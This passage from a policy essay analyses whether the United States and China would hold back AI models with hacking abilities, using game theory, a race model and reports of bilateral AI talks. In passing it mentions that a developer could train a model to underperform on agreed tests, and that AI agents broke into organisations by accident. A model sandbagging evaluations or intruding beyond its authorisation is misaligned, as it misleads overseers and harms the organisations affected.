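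Both explanations can be right about different entries. ChinaTalk classifies the AI controls on large models and chip design mainly as intellectual property protection, and those on cyber capabilities mainly as state security measures. The entries on hacking are therefore better evidence of concern about misuse than the list as a whole.

An export ban, however, limits only what foreigners can get. It doesn't stop the People's Liberation Army or the Ministry of State Security from using the same technology, and may give them an advantage over foreign services that can't obtain it. Nothing in the draft restrains the Chinese state's own use of AI for hacking.

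By that standard, American restrictions aren't restraint either. The Commerce Department's June order barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the American government, and the National Security Agency had Mythos Preview while the public did not. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* mentions the June order in its report on the Chinese proposal. The Chinese draft would be stricter than American rules on weights, since the United States has dropped its export control on the weights of the most advanced models. In practice, American companies keep their best weights closed without being told to, while Chinese companies have mostly published theirs.

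If Beijing keeps a hacking model off the internet because it wants a monopoly, extortion gangs still can't download it, so the motive hardly matters to their victims. It matters a great deal to a government that fears Chinese spies, because a closed Chinese model would leave the spies as well equipped as before and make it harder for foreigners to study what they are using.

### When each side would rather hold back

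A simple game can represent the choice. Suppose an American and a Chinese company have equally good hacking models. A country gains 2 points in sales and influence if its company releases its model. If only one company releases, criminals get the ability and attack both countries, and each country loses 3 points. If both release, each loses 4 instead. A country whose company holds back while the other releases loses another point because its customers leave. The points are arbitrary, but they make it easier to see what the decision depends on. In each cell of the table, the American result comes first.

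| | China holds back | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| **United States releases** | −1, −4 | −2, −2 |

The United States does better by doing whatever China does. If China holds back, holding back gives the United States 0 rather than −1, and if China releases, releasing gives it −2 rather than −4. China faces the same choice, and both countries prefer the outcome in which neither releases. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

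Even here, both countries may release their models because neither trusts the other to hold back. With these numbers, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. An agreement that raised American confidence in Chinese restraint from 50% to 80% would therefore change the US decision from releasing to holding back, even if neither country's interests changed.

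Now suppose that a release earns 3.5 points instead of 2. A country that releases alone gets 0.5, compared with 0 if both hold back. If both release, each gets −0.5. Whatever the other does, each country now prefers to release, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and to solve it the countries would need a penalty of more than half a point for releasing, as well as trust. Sacks and Bessent argue as though the United States were in this second game, or one where a release earns even more.

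A country can also prefer to hold back no matter what its rival does. Suppose the first release again earns 2 points, but a second one adds 4 points of damage to each country instead of 1, perhaps because the second model is much stronger. If its rival has already released, a country then gets −5 by releasing and −4 by holding back.

The table assumes that the two models are equal, but for the first months after an American advance, the American model is better. No Chinese company has a comparable model to release then, so the American developer is in effect choosing from the left-hand column, whatever China intends. Someone who expects no restraint from China can therefore still support a short delay.

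### Close rivals and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses a mathematical model to study how a race affects caution. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1. Its speed is its ability minus its caution, and the fastest team wins. The winner's level of caution is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

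Each team values a disaster at 0 and its own safe victory at 1. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the *enmity* between the teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses caution of 0.6, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.4. With enmity of 1, the follower would rather do that than lose, so the leader has to be less careful to stay in front. The leader is safe only when its caution falls to 0.2, because the follower then can't overtake it even with no caution at all. The chance of disaster is then 80%.

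In general, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, doubling the lead or halving the enmity doubles the caution to 0.4. The formula supports Amodei's wish for a larger lead, but making the rivals less afraid of each other's victory works equally well in the model. A policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity leaves caution unchanged. Chip controls that Beijing regards as hostile could do this if the teams don't start at full enmity.

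Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that, surprisingly, teams tend to take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's ability. A team that knows it is narrowly behind has a strong reason to cut corners, and the leader then has to respond. For two teams with enmity of 1 and ability anywhere from 0 to 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own ability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both know both. With less enmity and a narrower range of ability, the risk can be higher when each team knows only its own ability than when both know both.

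This isn't a reason for Washington and Beijing to stop talking. In the model, the dangerous information is about the teams' ability, and the teams can't make a deal or check each other's precautions. Two governments could compare safety methods without revealing how good their best AI models are. But an announcement such as Anthropic's in April tells rivals both that the company is being careful and that it is ahead.

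The race model also fits decisions about training AI systems better than decisions about releasing them. It describes a single race for a prize that ends the competition, while developers make release decisions several times a year and can change course after seeing what their rivals do. Repeated decisions usually make cooperation easier, because each side can respond the next time if the other stops cooperating.

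### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's Commerce Ministry gave a similar reason for its draft ban five months later. Both governments have therefore said publicly that they want to keep hacking models from criminals, the aim that matters most for release decisions.

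US and Chinese officials held the first talks of their AI dialogue in September, as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said the talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

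On 10 November he added that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be a useful start, because the two countries need a common way to identify dangerous models before they can agree to withhold them.

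Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never take major military action without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Xi's published remarks were more general, calling for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The understanding concerns weapons and does not limit which models companies may sell.

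AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His complaint has some basis, since a Chinese-linked group ran its cyberattack campaign mostly on a DeepSeek model. But he argued for both racing China and talking to it in the same interview.

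United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of talks would take place on 27 November. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

None of the announced agreements obliges the United States or China to hold back a model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Amodei's proposal to coordinate with authoritarian governments would need much more than the two countries have accepted.

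The incident channel is the most practical result so far. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations this year, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing that it wasn't an attack. The investor Stephen Wu asks who will answer at each end, and whether the agreement defines an incident. The definition might cover the theft of a model, for example, or only break-ins that used AI. The channel would help after a dangerous release, but neither side has promised to use it before one.

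### Checking that a model has been withheld

Countries could easily check whether a rival's companies had released hacking models despite an agreement to hold them back. A company can't secretly publish weights for the whole world, or sell a model to millions of customers without foreigners noticing. American testers already download Chinese open models and measure their hacking ability within weeks, and Chinese testers can do the same with American ones. An agreed test would therefore be enough to check a promise not to publish weights above a certain level of ability, without inspectors.

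Most of the arguments would be about the test. Chinese models compare much better with American ones on some hacking skills than on others, so each government could choose the measure that suited it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the agreed tasks. Closed models are even harder to test, because a company can give foreign testers a weaker version than the one it gives favoured customers.

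It is much harder to check that a state isn't using a model its companies have withheld. Somebody can copy the weights to a government data centre, and the model leaves no public trace until an attack is discovered. Even then, investigators may not be able to tell which model the attackers used, as CrowdStrike found with the second model in the DeepSeek campaign. Inspectors inside the companies could see more, but neither government is likely to let in the other's inspectors, because they could also learn how to build the models.

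Washington and Beijing could verify a promise to keep hacking models from the public far more easily than a promise not to use them for espionage. The first promise would protect hospitals and water companies from criminals without requiring either country's intelligence service to give anything up. But if a company broke it by publishing a model's weights, the other country would find out only after the damage was permanent.
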